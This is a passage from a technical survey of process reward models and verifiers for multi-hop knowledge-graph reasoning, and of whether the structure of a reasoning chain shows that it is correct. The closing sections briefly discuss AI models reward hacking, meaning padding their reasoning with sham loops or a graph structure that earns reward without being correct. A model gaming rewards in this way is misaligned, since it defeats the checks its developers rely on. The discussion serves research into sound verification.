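
| Scorer | Trained on | ComplexWebQuestions, Hit@1 | ComplexWebQuestions, F1 | WebQSP, Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPRM's path scorer | Graph paths | 63.4% | 42.8 | 73.5% |
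| Skywork-Reward | General preferences | 57.6% | 34.7 | 73.3% |
| RLHFlow PRM, DeepSeek data | Steps | 57.2% | 35.7 | 68.2% |
| RLHFlow PRM, Mistral data | Steps | 55.4% | 34.3 | 73.2% |
| Implicit PRM (DPO) | Mathematics outcomes | 56.5% | 35.4 | 72.7% |

The path scorer leads by about six points on the harder questions and by 0.2 points on the easier ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it has learned the graph's structure, which should matter more on longer paths. But it is also the only scorer in the table trained on this kind of question. The closest comparison is the implicit PRM, which uses the same formula and training method but was trained on mathematical solutions. It scores 6.9 points lower, which suggests that the training data matter but doesn't show why.

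None of the reported ablations tests whether the scorer gets worse when it is retrained without the broken-link pairs. They remove either the exchange of data between the scorers, which lowers the full system's Hit@1 on ComplexWebQuestions from 73.0% to 68.2%, or the alternating rounds, which lowers it to 72.3%. The exchange clearly helps, but it also gives each scorer more examples.

In a further experiment, the text scorer got better at telling true paths from false ones after training on path data. However, the 800 test pairs were of the same kind as that extra training data, and Wang and colleagues don't separate the results by type of fault, so the gain could come entirely from detecting wrong entities and relations. With 1,000 training pairs per scorer, an eighth of the full data, the system's F1 on ComplexWebQuestions fell only from 59.9 to 58.4, which is also consistent with quick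 adaptation to a new kind of material.

The headline improvement of 16.6% is relative. The full system reached a Hit@1 of 73.0%, which is 10.4 percentage points above the best earlier system, RoG (62.6%). Its F1 of 59.9 is only half a point above that of the best earlier system on that measure, GNN-RAG (59.4).

These two measures diverge partly because Wang and colleagues count a question as correct for Hit@1 if a right answer appears anywhere in the system's output, and they request as many answers as possible in the final prompt. A long list improves Hit@1, but the wrong answers in it lower F1. The path scorer's advantage over Skywork-Reward is more trustworthy because it appears in both measures. Used alone, the path scorer has an F1 of 42.8, far below that of GNN-RAG, which uses the graph without any reward model.

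None of the three faults covers the Curie shortcut, because the triple (Marie Curie, place of work, Paris) has the right entities, a real relation and no gap. It could appear as a "true" path in training, since the language model that writes those paths only has to connect the entity in the question to the known answer.

### Letting one bad hop sink the path

A judge also has to combine its scores for separate hops, and averaging them can hide a serious mistake. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this risk compensation in *SCPRM*. They worry about it most in medicine and law. In medicine, for example, a path might run through an irrelevant symptom and still end at the right disease.

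Suppose a judge puts the risk of error at 0.05 for the first hop, 0.6 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The hops' safety scores are then 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95. Their average is 0.77, which makes the path look fairly safe, but their product is 0.36. The product can't exceed the second hop's score of 0.40, however safe the other hops are.

Multiplying the hop scores also penalises longer paths, as it does longer written solutions when step scores are multiplied. If each hop has a risk of 0.2, a two-hop path scores 0.64 and a four-hop path scores 0.41.

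SCPRM tries to offset this with a second term, which estimates how well the path so far matches the kind of path the question calls for. For a question about which microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) are involved in breast cancer, the expected sequence of types is disease, gene, microRNA. Chen and colleagues call this sequence the schema. A language model extracts it from the question, with human review. During training, a frozen model turns the expected schema and the path's own types into vectors, and the target is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. A perfect match gives 1, and a distance of 1 gives 0.37. The judge learns to predict this value, w, from the question and the path alone. The complete score for a path of k hops is

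score = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k) × w

where p₁ to p_k are the risks. (The paper uses the logarithm of this score, which ranks paths in the same order.)

A one-hop path with a risk of 0.1 that leaves most of the schema unfinished, so that w is 0.4, scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A three-hop path with the same risk per hop that completes the schema, so that w is 0.9, scores higher, at 0.9³ × 0.9 ≈ 0.66. The longer of two paths with equal w and equal risk per hop still scores lower, but this length penalty matters less when the question needs the extra hops.

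Relations with different meanings can connect the same types of entity. For example, Pierre Curie's place of birth and place of death both link a person to a place, so checking types against the schema can't distinguish them. *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) identifies this as one of the main difficulties of the task, because a path can end at an entity of the right type and still violate a condition in the question. SCPRM has to use its risk scores to detect such errors.

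Chen and colleagues trained the judge on pairs of good and bad paths, and required the good one to score higher both at the end and at the first bad step. The judge therefore receives information about where the error is, which DPRM's path scorer does not. They then tested how often it ranked the good path first, using questions about microRNAs and disease, questions about Chinese criminal law, and ComplexWebQuestions. These are the results for judges built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

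| Judge | Medical | Legal | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 91.8% | 86.7% | 80.2% |
| CRM, which multiplies step scores | 91.5% | 87.0% | 79.6% |
| SCPRM | 95.3% | 88.1% | 81.9% |

SCPRM came first in every comparison, but only its lead on the medical questions is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 1.5 points. CRM's results, in the middle row, count against the argument about risk compensation. CRM already multiplies its step scores, yet it beat the ordinary PRM in only one of nine comparisons across three sizes of base model and three sets of questions. Its bias against long paths may have cancelled the benefit of multiplying, or compensation may seldom be a problem on paths this short.

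The false paths for ComplexWebQuestions are also a fairly easy test. Chen and colleagues made them by replacing an entity or relation at random, which will rarely produce a plausible path that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason.

The ablations show large losses from removing either part of the score. The measure is the share of questions with a right answer among the top three for medicine and law, or in first place for ComplexWebQuestions:

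| Version | Medical | Legal | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCPRM | 85.0% | 82.3% | 73.3% |
| Without the product of safeties | 72.9% | 72.6% | 61.9% |
| Without the schema term | 78.3% | 69.7% | 62.5% |

These losses probably overstate what each part contributes. Without the schema term, SCPRM is a product of step safeties, much like CRM. But in the ranking test on ComplexWebQuestions, the reduced version got 71.3% of pairs right, while CRM got 79.6%, so something else must have gone wrong when the researchers removed the term. They also didn't try averaging the safeties instead of multiplying them while keeping everything else the same, which would test risk compensation directly.

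SCPRM, which guides a tree search through the graph, beat the better of two systems that prompt GPT-4o-mini to explore the graph by 1.96 points in medicine, 1.06 in law and 0.51 on ComplexWebQuestions. The paper's headline gain of 1.18% is the mean of these three. SCPRM's results varied by 1.9, 2.2 and 3.3 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. It may still be useful that a small trained model can perform about as well as a commercial one, but the comparison is weak evidence about the schema or the product, because the systems also differ in model, training and search.

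### Right answers by the wrong path

Annotating paths is expensive, so developers usually derive path labels from annotated answers, which lets spurious paths that reach the right answer into the training data. In *Reward on Path*, Gao and colleagues give the example of a question about the language spoken in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. Five candidate paths reach the answer. One goes from the newspaper to its circulation area and then to the languages spoken there. Another goes straight to the language the newspaper is printed in, which happens to be the same. An earlier method that uses GPT-4o to pick the best path chose the direct path.

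Gao and colleagues' judge is trained from answers alone, without treating every path that reaches an answer as correct. It scores relation paths, which list the relations without the entities in between, such as "spouse, then place of birth". For each question, a program collects every relation path that reaches an answer within two or three hops and a random sample of paths that don't. A small network takes the question and the relations and produces a score s for each path. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts s into a probability that the path is good.

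Paths that reach the same answer form a group and share the credit for it. The group's prediction is a weighted average of its paths' probabilities, with each weight proportional to e^s, where s is the path's score, so the highest-scoring path counts most. The training loss is the negative log of the group's prediction. Suppose two paths in a group have scores of 2 and −1. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27 and their weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so the group's prediction is 0.85 and its loss is 0.16. If each path had its own "correct" label, the weaker one would add a loss of 1.31, and training would raise its score. Under grouped credit, training slightly lowers that score, because shifting weight to the stronger path raises the group's prediction.

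The penalty on paths that also lead to wrong answers helps determine which path should rank higher, which the group term can't do alone. For each path, the penalty is −log(1 − probability) multiplied by the path's impurity, the share of entities at its end that are not correct answers.

Since the penalty doesn't affect the Curie shortcut in the three-triple graph, the judge has to learn from other questions to prefer the longer path. People often work somewhere other than where their spouse was born, so the place-of-work path will miss the answer or return wrong ones, and the judge can learn which relations reliably answer questions worded that way. This should fail when the shortcut is usually right too. For instance, siblings usually share a nationality, so a question about a sibling's nationality gives the judge little reason to prefer the longer path.

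Unlike the tests of DPRM and SCPRM, the main check on this judge pits it against paths that all reach the right answer. WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions come with database queries that express what each question means, and Gao and colleagues took the reference path from the query. They selected questions with several answer-reaching paths and measured how often each scorer ranked the reference path first:

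| Scorer | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between question and path | 56.9% | 29.3% |
| Match between the path's answers and the correct ones | 71.3% | 22.2% |
| Same network, every answer-reaching path labelled correct | 55.7% | 25.7% |
| Same network, answer-reaching paths ranked above others | 72.8% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| *Reward on Path* judge | 90.2% | 71.8% |

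The third and last rows use the same network and answer labels, and differ only in how training assigns credit. That difference raises accuracy on the harder questions from 25.7% to 71.8%, which is the best evidence here that a judge can learn which paths fit a question without any labelled paths. The second row shows how often paths retrieve the correct answers by coincidence. Even a scorer that is given the correct answers, and picks the path that retrieves them most exactly, finds the reference path less than a quarter of the time on ComplexWebQuestions.

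These were training questions, so the judge had already seen their answers, though not their reference paths. On development questions it did almost as well, at 88.3% and 70.3%. Some of the judgments counted as errors may be correct, because each query supplies only one reference path and the graph may contain others that mean the same thing.

Better path labels also improved the final answers. In the full system, the judge trains a language model to generate relation paths, a program follows them through the graph, and GPT-4o answers using what the paths return. With the better labels, answer F1 on ComplexWebQuestions was 62.8, compared with 57.5 when the judge was trained with every path that reached the answer labelled correct. F1 fell to 46.8 when the judge did not have access to the question.

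The generator is first trained to match the judge's preferences, then trained further on paths it generates itself. Rewarding every path that reaches an answer in the second stage gives an F1 of 61.0, slightly below the 61.5 from the first stage alone. Weighting that reward by the judge's score raises F1 to 62.8.

Gao and colleagues also used the judge to choose or weight training paths for two existing retrievers, without changing the retrievers' designs. For RoG, which generates relation paths, F1 rose from 53.6 to 57.7 on ComplexWebQuestions and from 67.0 to 72.4 on WebQSP. For SubgraphRAG, which scores individual triples, F1 rose less, from 59.2 to 60.5 on ComplexWebQuestions and from 76.1 to 78.2 on WebQSP. The judge's preferences therefore transfer between retrievers. These tests all used the same graph and questions, so they don't show that the judge could score paths in medicine or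 law.

Even a perfect path judge would leave many questions answered incompletely or wrongly. The system gave incomplete or wrong answers to 46% of the questions in ComplexWebQuestions. In about half of those cases, it had generated the reference path, but GPT-4o failed to draw the right answer from it.

### Judging paths and making diagnoses

Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, asked whether a language model that learns to judge paths in a medical knowledge graph also gets better at medicine. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and that doctors do a similar kind of checking when they weigh which findings support a diagnosis.

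Their graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, which Kansal and Jha also used. A program picks out the medical concepts in a hospital patient's progress note, then follows every path of up to two hops from each concept. A path counts as valid if it ends at a diagnosis the doctors recorded, and as invalid otherwise. This produced 27,535 training examples from 326 notes.

The examples were turned into five tasks. In three, the model reads the note and selects the one valid path out of two, the one valid path out of ten, or all the valid paths out of ten. In the other two, it is given the start of a valid path and supplies either the next hop or all the remaining hops.

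They tried eight training methods on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The simplest trains the model to imitate the right choice. Another averages the parameters of two imitation-trained models, and two more follow imitation with either DPO or reinforcement learning. Two are recipes from earlier work on reasoning reward models, RM-R1 and DogeRM. The last two train the model to produce an explanation and a choice as separate tasks, and one of these adds reinforcement learning afterwards.

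The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference text appears in the output in the same order. It runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a percentage of correct choices, because a wrong path that shares words with the right one earns partial credit. The table shows scores for choosing one path out of ten and for writing the patient's diagnoses from a note:

| Model | Training | Choosing the path | Writing the diagnoses |
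|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Averaged parameters | 62.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Explanation and choice, then reinforcement learning | 76.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Explanation and choice, then reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 22.2 |

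All three models became good at choosing paths. Qwen2.5 was worst at diagnosis after the training that made it best at judging paths, and Gemma's diagnoses hardly changed. Qwen3's diagnoses improved, but its initial score was so low that it was probably failing to follow the format. Training Qwen3 directly on diagnosis gave a score of 22.2.

The results on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, are more encouraging than the paper's summary suggests. Khatwani and colleagues tested only the questions about diagnosis and found that path training raised accuracy from 63.7% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 57.0% for Qwen3 and from 31.1% to 43.4% for Gemma. The gain for Qwen2.5 is about three questions out of 251, but the other two are substantial. For Qwen3, path training also beat training on MedQA itself, which gave 50.6%. Choosing a path is also a multiple-choice task, so practice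 at picking from a list may explain part of the gains.

A language model graded written diagnoses and their reasoning on a five-point clinical scale. Qwen2.5's score rose from 2.68 to 2.79, while Qwen3's and Gemma's fell. In the results, the Qwen2.5 version that improved was the one with averaged parameters, although the improvement is credited to reinforcement learning in the discussion section.

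Path judging transferred poorly even between tasks that look almost the same. Untrained Qwen2.5 scored 78.5 when choosing between two paths, but only 33.3 after training on choices among ten. Training on choices between two also lowered the score, to 74.6. DPO, which directly compares a valid path with an invalid one, cut the score for choosing among ten from 52.6 to 15.1, below that of the untrained model. The models seem to have mostly learned what kind of output each task expects.

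The labels may be part of the problem, because any path that reaches the diagnosis within two hops counts as valid, whatever it passes through. One reference path in the paper goes from "Elevated k", meaning high potassium, to a group of terms related to chronic kidney disease, and then to "K excess", another term in that group. The first and last terms name the same condition, and the path connects them only because both are in the group. When a trained model had to supply the last hop, it wrote "Hyperkalemia", the usual medical term for high potassium, and was marked wrong. The "invalid" labels are doubtful too, since a path to a condition that the patient had but the doctors didn't record counts as a mistake.

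The study also doesn't test the most natural use of a judge, which is choosing among diagnoses written by another model. A model can be a good verifier without being a good problem-solver. TIPS, for example, made a model much better at finding errors in mathematics without making it better at solving problems. The weak transfer is therefore good evidence against training on path selection as a way to teach diagnosis, but weaker evidence against using the trained model to check someone else's reasoning.

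### The same questions on a larger graph

Results for path judges also depend on which graph supplies the paths. Benchmark developers often cut a large graph down to the part around their questions, which removes many of the incorrect paths. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (October 2026) measured this effect in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, using PathQuestion and PathQuestion-Large, two benchmarks of two-hop and three-hop questions. Each comes with a small filtered graph and the larger graph it was taken from. The researchers kept the questions, answers and reference paths fixed and changed only the graph. For PathQuestion-Large, the graph grew from 5,597 triples to 831,940.

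They tested systems that start at the entity in the question and choose one link at a time. One was MINERVA, a policy that learns to walk through a graph by reinforcement learning, which they trained and tuned separately on each graph. They also prompted three small language models without further training. These are results for PathQuestion-Large, where path overlap is an F1 score that compares the links taken with those in the reference path:

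| Navigator | Right answer, filtered graph | Right answer, source graph | Path overlap, filtered | Path overlap, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 54.1% | 7.8% | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 81.2% | 30.5% | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| MINERVA | 94.1% | 83.6% | 0.73 | 0.40 |

On the filtered graph, a program that picks links at random gets more than half the questions right. Each point along the reference paths has about four options in the filtered graph, compared with 154 in the source graph. A high score on the filtered graph is therefore weak evidence that a system can tell good links from bad ones.

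MINERVA's results show that a trained policy can reach right answers through spurious paths. On the larger source graph, it still reaches a right answer 83.6% of the time, but its paths overlap much less with the reference paths. That graph contains more paths that follow the same relations as the reference paths, so Hernandez and colleagues checked whether MINERVA was using them. Crediting all such paths raised its overlap only from 0.40 to 0.42, which shows that MINERVA was mostly reaching the answers through other relations.

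Sometimes that is reasonable, because many of the reference paths are odd. In PathQuestion-Large, 95% of the three-hop paths visit some entity more than once, and for a third of the questions the starting entity is a correct answer. One question is "what is the recording of recording of Robin_Hood's recording?", and its reference path never leaves the starting entity.

The larger source graph also contains correct answers that are missing from the answer key. One PathQuestion question asks for the child of Shah Shuja's parent, and the only answer in the filtered graph is Shah Shuja himself, a Mughal prince. The source graph adds three of his brothers, including the emperor Aurangzeb, but they count as wrong under the original key. Accepting every answer reachable through the question's relations raised MINERVA's accuracy on PathQuestion's source graph from 56.0% to 70.6%, still well below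 its 83.8% on the filtered graph by the same standard.

Policies trained on the filtered graphs did much worse when the researchers moved them to the source graphs, even though the source graphs still contained every right answer and reference path. Policies trained on the source graphs answered about as well or better when moved to the filtered graphs, and they followed the reference paths more closely.

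Hernandez and colleagues tested navigators rather than reward models, but a judge that ranks candidate paths also has to deal with more alternatives, and more plausible ones. Gao and colleagues drew their candidates from reduced portions of Freebase. Even there, every scorer they tested became less accurate as the number of paths reaching the answer to each question grew, though their own judge's accuracy fell the most slowly. Researchers could measure how much a judge's accuracy depends on the filtering by having it rank paths for the same questions on both the filtered graph and the source graph.

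## Whether the shape of a reasoning chain shows that it is correct

Some of DPRM's training paths are wrong only because they contain a broken link. Written arguments also have a shape, or topology. If sound arguments tended to have a different shape from unsound ones, a program could judge a solution without any knowledge of the subject. It might also work better on new subjects than most learned verifiers do.

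### From a written solution to a graph

Researchers turn a solution into a graph by making each step a node and deciding which nodes to join. Some join a step to every later step that uses it. Others use a language model to turn each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and join steps whose embeddings are close together.

Here is a correct five-step solution to the problem about Maya's pens:

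1. Maya pays with a £20 note for four pens at £3 each.
2. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
3. 20 − 12 = 8.
4. Taking off one pen at a time leaves 17, 14, 11 and then 8.
5. Both methods give £8.

Step 2 uses step 1, step 3 uses steps 1 and 2, step 4 uses step 1, and step 5 uses steps 3 and 4. That makes six edges. The graph is in one piece, and if we ignore the direction of the edges, the number of independent loops is

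edges − nodes + pieces = 6 − 5 + 1 = 2

One loop runs through steps 1, 2 and 3. The other runs through steps 1, 3, 5 and 4, and it exists because the solution reaches £8 by two methods.

With embeddings, the graph depends on how close two steps must be before they count as joined. Persistent homology, a technique from topology, avoids picking one cut-off. It raises the cut-off gradually and records when each loop appears and disappears. Whenever three steps are all within the cut-off of one another, it fills in the triangle between them, and a loop disappears once filled triangles cover the hole in it. Suppose the embeddings of steps 1, 3, 5 and 4 form a square with sides of length 1, and step 2 lies halfway between steps 1 and 3:

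| Cut-off | Separate pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 1.12 | 1 | 0 |

The small loop through steps 1, 2 and 3 never appears, because its triangle fills in at once. The larger loop has a persistence, or lifetime, of 1.12 − 1 = 0.12. If the solution skipped step 2 and the other embeddings stayed the same, that loop would last until 1.41 and its persistence would more than triple, to 0.41, although the argument would be essentially the same.

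Wrong sums can leave the shape unchanged, as in the faulty three-step solution to this problem. The shape also stays the same here if the pens are wrongly totalled at £14, leaving £6, and taking off one pen at a time wrongly leaves £17, £14, £10 and then £6, so the two methods still agree. The embeddings would probably barely change either. Shape could still be statistical evidence of correctness, for example if models are more likely to confirm a result by a second method when the result is right.

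### Loops and right answers

*Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.74 for separating right answers from wrong ones by loop persistence alone. This means that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. Across eight sets of questions, from grade-school arithmetic to questions about several documents, the AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78.

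These loops come from a graph that combines several sampled solutions to each question. The researchers merged steps with nearly the same meaning, and the graph typically had 80 to 120 nodes on the mathematics problems. A loop can therefore appear because two separate attempts reached the same intermediate result. Agreement between attempts is already a good sign of a right answer, which is why majority voting works, but the researchers report no AUC for agreement alone. The distances between steps also depend on the model's confidence and on a language model's verdict on whether two steps support or contradict each other, so the "shape" already includes some judgement of the content.

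The figure is uncertain because an appendix gives an AUC of 0.67 for what it describes as the primary collection of datasets, without explaining the difference. HotpotQA has the highest AUC in the main results, at 0.78, but 0.62 in the appendix.

Several of the same researchers had reached a more cautious conclusion two months earlier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, compared three ways of prompting a model. It can reason in a single chain, explore a tree of alternatives, or build a graph in which alternatives can merge. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of loops in brackets:

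| Model and questions | Chain | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, grade-school problems | 67.0% (0.08) | 75.5% (0.27) | 79.0% (0.70) |
| GPT-4o-mini, competition problems | 47.5% (0.12) | 61.7% (0.25) | 65.7% (0.56) |
| GPT-3.5, general knowledge | 54.5% (0.04) | 51.7% (0.27) | 52.9% (0.36) |

In the first two rows, the methods with more loops are more accurate. In the third, the plain chain has the fewest loops and the best accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that the number of loops predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the running time, which are both signs of broad exploration. But when they looked only at the path leading to the final answer, accuracy was higher for shorter paths with fewer loops.

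Loop counts can hardly show whether an ordinary chain is correct. An average of 0.12 loops per solution means that at least 88% of the solutions have none, and the count can't distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones among these. The difference in loops between the three methods may also come partly from the encoding, because the researchers added position information to the embeddings differently for each method.

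The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest, because both link loops to right answers when the graph covers everything the model explored. They differ on whether loops add anything to simpler measures, and only the earlier study compared loops with length. Li and colleagues ran some of the same competition problems through all three methods, which removes differences in difficulty between the methods. But an easy question may still produce matching attempts, persistent loops and a right answer, even if the loops contribute nothing. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare right and wrong solutions of about the same length to the same question.

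Other papers disagree about whether good reasoning is complex or simple. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) reports more cycles in graphs of reasoning models' internal representations than in those of base models. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that good reasoning is simple, and compares the complexity of 48 models' reasoning on 30 competition problems with their scores on a general capability index. Both papers compare models that differ in training and writing style as well as accuracy, so differences in complexity may not reflect correctness.

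### Abandoned branches

Abandoned branches may be more informative about correctness than loops. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measures the share of a solution's steps that belong to attempts the model abandons. Across ten reasoning models, this share predicted correctness better than length or the amount of reviewing did. It was also the best of these measures for choosing among several solutions. Editing out the failed branches raised accuracy, which suggests that they cause errors in the reasoning that follows.

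Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, got a much weaker result with a similar idea. They had a language model identify which earlier steps each step needs, then used this to find the steps that don't lead to the answer. The share of the model's reliance on earlier text that went into those steps had no consistent relationship with correctness. When they removed those steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

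Both results may be right, because a step off the path can be a harmless aside, while an abandoned branch usually contains something that went wrong. The models in the second study also weren't specialised reasoning models, and the largest averaged about 600 tokens per solution on competition problems, which leaves less room for long failed attempts.

The relationship between a reasoning chain's length and its success varies by model. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), the correlation between step count and success on hard programming tasks was 0.79 for one model and weak for others, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the full set of tasks, successful and failed attempts by most models differed by one step or less on average.

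In medicine, *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tests whether models reason in a similar way about similar cases. The researchers turned 750 written diagnoses by five models into graphs with fixed types of node and edge. Graphs for similar cases were barely more alike than graphs for dissimilar ones. Two models' graphs were also about as similar when both diagnoses were right as when both were wrong. The paper acknowledges that its similarity measure has limited reliability, so the measure could have missed a real pattern.

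### A network that classifies long chains

Researchers can train a network on whole graphs to find useful patterns instead of choosing one measure themselves. In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) split long solutions into steps at words such as "So" and "Wait". A small language model labels whether each new step follows from or contradicts earlier ones, and these labels become the graph's edges. A graph neural network then predicts whether the final answer is right, but it doesn't identify which step is wrong.

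They used 8,000 solutions to questions in mathematics, science, programming and general subjects. Half had right answers, so guessing gives 50%. Their main comparison is with LCoT2Tree, the method in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), which uses a large language model to arrange the steps in a tree. The table averages the results for the two reasoning models on which they tested every method:

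| Classifier | Mathematics | Science | Programming | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 75.0% | 64.6% | 79.9% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| LCoT2Tree | 79.2% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| LCoT-GV | 70.3% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| LCoT-GV, structure only | 50.0% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 45.5% | 53.9% |

LCoT-GV leads LCoT2Tree by one point on average. (The paper gives the lead as 1.9 points, but its printed averages for LCoT2Tree don't match the individual results.) In mathematics, LCoT-GV does worse than a classifier that uses only the length of the solution.

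The last row comes closest to testing shape alone. Jaulmes and Alam replaced the step embeddings with facts about position, such as the number of parents and children, and accuracy fell to about chance except on programming. They conclude that most of the method's success comes from the meaning of the steps. That seems right for this network, but it doesn't prove that shape is uninformative. The features included each step's place in the chain, from which a network should be able to compute the length. Length alone gives almost 70%, so the structure-only version apparently failed to use information it had.

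### The graph inside the model

A graph drawn from the text of a reasoning chain may also misrepresent what the model relied on. Liu, Zhang and Lei gave a model the answer privately and told it not to mention this. On competition problems, the steps stated as support for the final answer then failed to explain 5.0% of what the answer depended on, up from 3.1%.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, avoid this problem by examining the calculation that produces each step. They work with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and proceed in four stages:

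1. They replace part of each layer with a trained substitute, called a transcoder, that does roughly the same calculation with units that are easier to interpret. One unit might respond to multiplication, for example.
2. For each reasoning step, they trace how the input words and active units influence one another and the output. The result is a graph.
3. They reduce the graph to a list of numbers, including how many units are active, how strongly they fire, how certain the output is, and how densely the units connect.
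4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

On artificial arithmetic problems, the method had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. On GSM8K's word problems, the figures were 0.70 and 0.63. The alternatives used the model's output probabilities or internal activations, and none was a PRM. The method's error rates are also too high for practical use. When it caught 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% of those in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say it takes too much computation for everyday verification.

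The classifier transferred poorly between tasks, even though all of them involved short calculations. These are the AUCs on each test set:

| Trained on | Logic expressions | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best alternative method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

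A classifier trained on arithmetic was barely better than chance on word problems, even though those problems consist largely of arithmetic. This suggests that bad reasoning doesn't have a common shape across subjects. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, much as VersaPRM improved with training data from many subjects.

Shape in the narrow sense, meaning how the graph connects, contributed least. Removing the features that describe it lowered the AUC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those that describe the strength and influence of individual units lowered it to 0.883.

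The researchers also corrected errors by changing single units in the model. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a highly active unit associated with multiplying. When they set that unit to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a unit that was too weak. These two cases are good evidence that particular units caused particular errors, but because the researchers changed only single units, the cases don't show that the graph's density or connections caused the errors.

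### Rewarding a good shape

Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, found that topological features predicted the quality of reasoning much better than standard graph measures did, and they propose using such features as a signal for reinforcement learning. However, a shape may accompany right answers only because no model has been trained to produce it. A model that checks its work may create a loop in its reasoning, but a model rewarded for loops can create one by writing a second calculation that repeats the first mistake. Predicting the quality of existing solutions doesn't test whether the features would stay informative after such training.

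Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, did train on shape. Their policy writes its reasoning as a graph, giving each step a number, a list of parent steps and a label such as "known" or "reflect". A program then rewards the graph for having the right format and for four other properties:

- Connectivity is 1 divided by the number of separate pieces.
- Reachability is 1 if a path leads from the start to the answer, and 0 otherwise.
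- The reverse-search reward is the share of steps that lead to the answer.
- The information ratio is the share of the text that lies on paths from the start to the answer.

The wrong five-step pen solution gets full marks on all four measures. A correct solution with one extra step that leads nowhere would score only 5/6 for reverse search. The policy also writes the list of parents itself, and the program doesn't check whether a listed parent actually supports the step.

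To limit the damage, the researchers let the graph add to the training signal only when it is above average among right answers, and increase the penalty only when it is below average among wrong ones. Otherwise, the graph has no effect. If half the answers to a question are right, a right answer starts at +0.5 and a wrong one at −0.5. A graph reward 0.3 above average raises the right answer to +0.8 but leaves the wrong one at −0.5.

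| 8-billion-parameter model | MATH sample | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of ordinary reasoning | 76.5% | 67.8% | 31.5% |
| Imitation of graph reasoning | 81.6% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Then ordinary reward training | 88.8% | 79.9% | 43.8% |
| Then the full method | 91.2% | 82.5% | 46.7% |
| Full method without connectivity | 91.4% | 81.6% | 45.1% |
| Full method without reachability | 87.5% | 79.3% | 40.2% |
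| Full method without reachability or reverse search | 83.1% | 76.6% | 35.8% |
| Full method without the safeguard | 84.2% | 76.2% | 32.5% |

Connectivity had little effect on accuracy and mainly shortened the solutions, for example from 11,200 to 7,040 tokens on AIME. Reachability and reverse search did help, since removing them in the ablations lowered accuracy on all three sets. But without those two, the remaining graph rewards left the model worse than ordinary reward training did. Perhaps the rewards for format and brevity have too much influence when no other graph rewards offset them. The full method beat ordinary reward training by only 2.4 to 2.9 points, which is less than one problem on AIME's 30.

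The last row matters most for rewarding a chain's shape. On every test set, the model trained with the same graph rewards but without the safeguard did worse than the one trained with ordinary rewards. On AIME, it also did worse than it had before reward training. Liu and colleagues attribute the safeguard's benefit to less reward hacking, though the accuracy figures alone don't establish the cause. The safeguard also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used when the answer is unknown, which is when a verifier would be most useful.

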